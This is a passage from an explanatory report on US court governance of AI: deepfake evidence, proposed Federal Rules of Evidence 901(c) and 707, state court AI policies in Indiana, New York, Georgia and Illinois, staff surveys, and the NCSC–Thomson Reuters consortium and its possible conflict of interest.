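| The judge thinks real and fake are equally likely | The court can admit the voicemail and then decide how much to trust it | The court excludes the voicemail |

The draft would help the tenant only if she could get past the first stage. She might do that with phone records showing no call that day. It is less clear whether her sworn statement that she never left the message would be enough, although it would be evidence and not just a claim that the voicemail is a deepfake. She would also have to notify the landlord before trial unless the court excused her, but she might not hear the voicemail until the hearing. An expert could cost more than the rent in dispute.

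The team's advice to keep the dispute away from the jury does not help when there is no jury, because the judge who rules on the voicemail has already heard it. The judge would do better to ask for the original message on the landlord's phone and the phone company's record of the call, and to give both sides a few days to get them. This would cost little and require no skill at spotting fakes.

The first stage of the draft test protects people with real recordings. If the tenant had a genuine recording of the landlord promising repairs, the landlord's lawyer could not force her to prove its authenticity under the higher standard just by calling it a deepfake. CivAI and NCSC staff say defense lawyers have already begun using the existence of deepfakes to cast doubt on real evidence.

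### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The federal committee wants a text of Rule 901(c) ready in case courts need it, but has not proposed adopting the rule. It found few examples of courts facing deepfakes. In a survey of 931 federal judges, 15 (under 2%) had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The survey could not count undetected fakes, and it is a poor guide to state courts, where many more people lack lawyers. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California state case, self-represented plaintiffs submitted a deepfake video of a witness as real testimony. The judge caught it because the face barely moved and the mannerisms seemed to repeat. CivAI described the fake as primitive by 2026 standards.

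Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 instead covers evidence that everyone knows came from AI, such as a facial recognition match. An expert who relies on such a result must show that the method is reliable, but existing rules do not clearly require this when the witness only ran the software. Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for experts to the AI output itself.

In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing the rule for comment. The committee later held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American Civil Liberties Union and others said the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department thought the expert rule already covered AI evidence, according to the law firm Proskauer. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

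On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule but rewrote it. Under the new text, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the result, and would have to notify the other side. The text replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", using the same legal definition of AI that the team had quoted in August 2024 and taken to include spell check. The rule should still exclude such trivial uses, because it applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person.

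The new version would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years away at the earliest. The committee planned to ask technology experts at an October 2026 symposium whether either rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

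The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed treating AI output as hearsay, under the rules that generally stop witnesses from repeating what other people told them. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he argues that no rule now squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin answers that hearsay law also has a well-developed system for deciding which statements courts should admit.

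Bellin writes that the states have not agreed on a solution either. Louisiana acted early with a 2025 law requiring lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. That duty would apply to the landlord's lawyer in the eviction case, but not to a landlord without a lawyer. California's court system was still developing guidance on AI-generated evidence in early 2026.

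## What did state courts do with the guidance, and who carried the work on?

Many state courts adopted AI policies after the team began publishing, but few credited it. Indiana and New York, which both had members on the team, credited it most clearly. Some states acted before the team existed, and others relied mainly on their own committees. NCSC continued the work through a guide for courts and a partnership with the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells AI tools to lawyers and courts.

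### Credit, resemblance and coincidence

The best evidence that the team influenced a court is a mention of the team by that court, though even this can be weak. The AI committee of the Arizona Supreme Court lists the team's resource page and three of its papers (*Talking Points*, *Getting Started* and *Platform Considerations*) next to a primer for federal judges. The committee therefore knew about the papers, but the list doesn't show what it took from them. Arizona's October 2024 rule uses its own terms and sorts AI tools into those approved for all purposes, those approved only for public content, and those that staff may not use at all.

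A policy's resemblance to the team's advice is weaker evidence of influence, because the advice was broad enough to fit very different policies. In its September 2025 guide, *AI Readiness*, the National Center for State Courts compared policies from eight states. Arizona, Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, South Carolina and Utah allowed only the tools or uses that the court had approved. Connecticut was the strictest, requiring a supervisor's approval for each use of a language model. South Dakota and the technology office of Kentucky's courts instead let staff choose, as long as they followed guidelines. The team had offered both Utah's and Kentucky's policies as examples in April 2024, so a court could follow its advice and end up with either kind of policy.

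Some courts did not need the team to get started. According to the National Center for State Courts' list of state policies, Utah's interim rules date from 25 October 2023, seven weeks before the team launched. New Jersey's chief justice set up two AI groups in 2023, one for issues that affect the public and lawyers and one for the courts' own use. Connecticut's framework appears to date from 1 February 2024, the same month the team published its first paper.

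The team and the state courts influenced each other. The team borrowed from Utah and Kentucky, and New Jersey court staff wrote a framework for other state courts, which the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) published. A court could also copy another state's policy from NCSC's website without using any of the team's advice. That would still count as a success for the team's collection of documents, but nobody could tell from the finished policy that it had happened.

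### Indiana

Indiana gave the team the most direct credit. Janelle O'Malley, who works for the state's court technology office, wrote in *Guardrails for the Future* (2025) that several state courts, including Indiana's, had drafted policies "armed with this guidance", and linked to the August 2024 document. The team's co-chair, Forkner, is chief administrative officer of Indiana's judiciary.

Indiana's AI committee first found out which AI software court staff were already using. It then asked whether AI needed new ethics rules and decided that the existing conduct rules for judges and lawyers were enough, because it was the user's behavior that needed regulating. The team had told courts to review their rules in this way.

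The policy for the Supreme Court's staff also repeats the team's division of AI into open and closed models, and some of the team's confusion about them. According to O'Malley, it warns employees that anything they enter into an open model becomes available to all other users. Public chatbots don't normally show one user's text to another, although the company may keep it. The policy's practical rules are sounder. Staff who want to use sensitive data must first consult the court's directors of technology and data governance, and vendors must promise not to feed court data into models that share it with other customers.

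In February 2026 the committee followed with model policies for trial courts (O'Malley, 2026, *From Guardrails to Toolkit*). Indiana's trial courts are based in counties and differ widely in staff, money and technical support, so the committee wrote a set of terms that each judge can adopt, change or reject. It added a checklist, a buyer's guide and a short introduction for judges new to AI.

The committee cautioned judges against banning AI completely, because common programs such as Microsoft Office now contain it and a total ban would cover software that courts use every day. This is a better reason than the team gave. The committee also replaced the team's two categories of models with three: open, closed, and closed-and-sequestered. Arizona's term "sequestered" presumably means that a court's data stays separate from other customers' data. If so, the third category fixes a weakness in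 the team's labels, since a product can be closed to the public while its vendor still pools what customers enter.

It is unclear how many trial courts have adopted the terms. Bloch, a judge in Hamilton County, told Mitzi Morris of the Indiana Capital Chronicle that he and his staff follow the county government's AI policy.

### New York

Chief Administrative Judge Zayas, a member of the team, created New York's advisory committee on AI in 2024. The committee has more than 40 members, including legislators, academics and practicing lawyers; the team had none of these. In a footnote in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), the committee called NCSC's AI materials "an especially valuable set of resources". It named both the team and the TRI/NCSC consortium but did not separate what it had learned from each.

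The committee's interim policy took effect in October 2025 and covers every judge and employee. They may use only approved generative AI tools, and must complete training and check everything a tool produces for errors and bias. The policy also forbids entering confidential or private information into any AI program that the court system does not manage, even if the information comes from a publicly available document (Wang, 2025, *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*). This is stricter than the team's advice to start with public data, and safer for court files that are public but sensitive.

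New York, however, approved the free version of ChatGPT, the kind of tool the team was most worried about. The committee may drop it now that the courts have Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which does not learn from what users enter. More than 200 judges and employees tested Copilot Chat for two months. The committee reported that the vast majority of early feedback was positive, but that doesn't measure how often the tool was wrong.

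New York also wrote a model rule on generative AI in court papers, which the team never did. The committee first considered whether a rule was necessary, since anyone who signs a filing in New York already certifies that it contains no false factual statements or frivolous arguments. It studied rules from around the country and advised against a separate rule for the state's business courts because it wanted one approach for the whole court system. The rule was still a proposal in January 2026, when the court system published *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026).

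### Georgia and Maryland

Georgia has the closest personal ties to the team, but the notes and resource list in the Judicial Council of Georgia's *Artificial Intelligence and Georgia's Courts* (2025) cite none of the team's papers. Boggs, then chief justice, ordered a study of AI on 13 August 2024, six days after the date on the team's longer guidance. The state asked NCSC for help, and NCSC assigned Cleary, Sachar and Zacharias, who had all staffed the team. Fader, another team member, gave the Georgia committee a presentation or information. The committee wrote that there was "no well-established or adopted standard" for a court AI policy. It may have meant a binding standard, but it evidently did not regard the team's guidance as one.

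Much of Georgia's advice still resembles the team's, including forming a working group, beginning with low-risk internal projects, and keeping a human in the loop. The committee likewise found the existing court and evidence rules generally adequate. Its policy template defines open systems as public platforms outside the court's control and closed systems as those the court manages or has authorized. These definitions are clearer than the team's because they depend on who controls the system rather than who can modify the model.

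The Georgia committee and the team disagreed about particular products. The committee considered even secure commercial versions of ChatGPT and Copilot unacceptable without significant analysis and testing, while the team had suggested chatbots for simple first tasks. But the committee called the AI research tools in Westlaw and Lexis generally acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with the error rates the team had cited from the Stanford study.

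The committee went further than the team on evidence by recommending that a neutral third party, such as a university, review recordings challenged as AI fakes. If the court paid, the review could help litigants who cannot afford an expert, but Georgia would still need to find universities willing to do the work quickly enough for an eviction hearing.

Maryland's guidelines allow employees and contractors to use only the generative AI tools that the judiciary's technology department has approved. The excerpts that the National Center for State Courts reprinted attribute the guidelines to the emergence of generative AI and do not credit the team. Fader led Maryland's judiciary while serving on the team, so he could have brought ideas from the team to Maryland or from Maryland to the team.

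### Illinois

Illinois had no member on the team and built its own system. Its task force recommended a policy that the state supreme court adopted, effective 1 January 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. NCSC later used the Illinois policy as a model for courts writing their own statements of principle.

On 24 November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a permanent AI committee to replace occasional advice with regular reports. Its 18 members will study risks to privacy and security, develop ethical standards, and recommend training and oversight. The chair, the retired judge Jeffrey Goffinet, was a co-chair of the task force. Illinois created the committee without having a seat on the team. The announcement mentions neither the team nor NCSC, but courts rarely list their background reading in press releases, so this does not rule out some influence.

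### What the court surveys can show

Surveys of court staff are a poor test of the guidance, but they show how far courts were from following it. For the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025), 443 judges and court professionals answered an online questionnaire between 26 March and 15 April 2025, about eight months after the team finished. Only 17% said their court had generative AI (18% in state courts and 14% in county and municipal courts).

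Low use could be consistent with the team's advice to start small and avoid confidential data. But LawNext reported that 70% of respondents said their court did not allow staff to use AI tools for court business, although the team had told courts in its eight-step sheet not to prohibit AI altogether. 75% said their court had provided no AI training. Either the advice had not reached most of these courts or they had not acted on it.

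The survey does not show which of those explanations is right. The published results count individual respondents, several of whom may work in the same court. The institute did not explain how it chose them, so the 17% may not represent courts nationally. A fair test of the guidance would compare the policies of courts that had read it with those of courts that had not.

The next survey, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), had only 116 respondents, plus two focus groups. About half said their court had an AI policy, a set of principles or a governance committee, and 39% said it offered AI training. Just over 10% said their court had built AI tools into its operations. The lower figure doesn't mean that use fell from 17%, because the sample was much smaller and the question appears to have been different.

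The 2026 survey also found that the vast majority of respondents used AI at work, mostly public platforms such as ChatGPT. Few courts provide their own tools, so many employees are probably choosing their own chatbots. The team had hoped internal policies would prevent this kind of unsupervised use.

### Who took over

NCSC had a successor ready before the team finished its work. On 27 June 2024, Thomson Reuters (2024) announced the TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium. It announced the consortium's first meeting on 7 August, the date on the team's longer guidance. The heads of NCSC and the Thomson Reuters Institute co-chaired the consortium. Two members of the team, Blackburne-Rigsby and Walker, joined at the start, along with a federal judge, law professors and the chair of a large law firm. A later list in the National Center for State Courts' *Our Mission & Members* includes Utah's court administrator.

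In February 2025 the TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium issued seven principles for courts. Most cover familiar topics, such as human oversight, accuracy, confidentiality and training. The consortium went further than the team on openness by asking courts to keep records of how they use AI and to seek the views of affected communities before adopting high-risk tools. It also supplied a checklist for individual users, in which three or more "no" answers in a section mean that the user needs to improve significantly.

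In its principles, the consortium classed anything that may affect a person's rights as high risk, but classed drafting a judicial opinion as only moderate risk, even though an opinion can decide whether a parent keeps custody of a child. By August 2025 the consortium was asking for closer review of draft opinions than of legal research, which is more consistent with its definition of high risk.

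The consortium has since produced much more than the team did. It updated its guidance and bench cards on AI-generated evidence in September 2026, according to the National Center for State Courts' *TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts*. A bench card is a short reference sheet that a judge can use during a hearing. The consortium also runs monthly webinars and offers free training for different court jobs. For the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, its researchers interviewed 13 judges in 10 states in late 2025 about how they were using or considering the tools.

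All three of Georgia's subcommittees were introduced to NCSC's sandbox for trying out AI tools, and Indiana's committee recommended the sandbox to trial judges in February 2026.

The *AI Readiness* guide came from a separate project, with a grant from the State Justice Institute, which funds improvements in state courts. The institute described it as building on earlier work by NCSC and others, and directed readers to the team's resource center. Andrea Miller, who had staffed the team, led the project. Fader, Omundson and Walker helped write the guide, and Marz and Zayas commented on drafts. Counting the consortium too, six of the team's eight members had some part in the later work.

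The guide turns the team's general advice into a schedule. Courts new to AI get a year-long plan with monthly meetings and suggested agendas. During that year, a committee writes principles and a policy, plans training, reviews the court's data and chooses a first project. Later chapters cover buying or building a tool and learning from the results. NCSC said the planning tool drew on the experience of the team, the consortium and the first states to set up AI committees.

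### Did the team formally end?

Nobody seems to have announced the team's end. In May 2025 NCSC still referred to "our AI Rapid Response Team" on its *Artificial intelligence* page, but only to introduce guides the team had developed. By November 2026 the consortium's main page did not mention the team. Forkner had said from the start that the members would stop meeting and that NCSC could keep the materials current. Most likely the members stopped meeting after the August 2024 guidance, and the two conferences saw no need to dissolve a temporary group.

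### A vendor's institute as partner

The handover gave Thomson Reuters, a commercial company, a role that it had not had on the team. The company sells Westlaw and CoCounsel, an AI assistant for legal work, and courts are among its customers. Thomson Reuters' *AI Policy Consortium Kicks Off Educational Series* (2024) reports that its head of product for CoCounsel co-hosted the consortium's first webinar, on the fundamentals of AI in US courts. The company already had ties to the National Center for State Courts, whose *Trends in State Courts 2025* (2025) thanks it for "ongoing provision of online legal resources and research support."

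The partnership seems to have drawn no published criticism. Neither partner's leader addressed the conflict of interest at the launch. The head of the institute said it wanted to promote fair, transparent and accountable uses of technology, and NCSC's president said the partners could lead the way by working together.

The conflict of interest exists even if nobody has abused it. The company gains when courts decide they need AI, and the institute runs the survey that measures how quickly they are adopting it. In a commentary for the institute, *Courts remain slow to AI adoption*, Warren (2025) called the slow pace "a potential missed opportunity". The consortium has also urged states to modernize their rules on who may practice law, which affect what AI legal products companies can sell to the public.

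The consortium's advice to courts does not obviously favor its sponsor. The consortium told courts to ask vendors how they had tested a tool's accuracy, to keep sensitive data out of training, and to start from a problem the court needs to solve. Such advice makes selling to courts harder. The partnership also brought in technical experts, whom the team had lacked. The risk of sponsor influence is greater in the consortium's choice of what to study, since a sponsor has little reason to pay for an independent test of its own products. NCSC could reduce this risk by publishing who pays for what and by having researchers with no stake in the products test them.

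Judges also have a vendor-free alternative, the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Judges from Colorado, Louisiana and Texas started this educational forum, which is open only to judges, according to Law360's *Judges In Colo., La. And Texas Launch Judge-Only AI Forum*.
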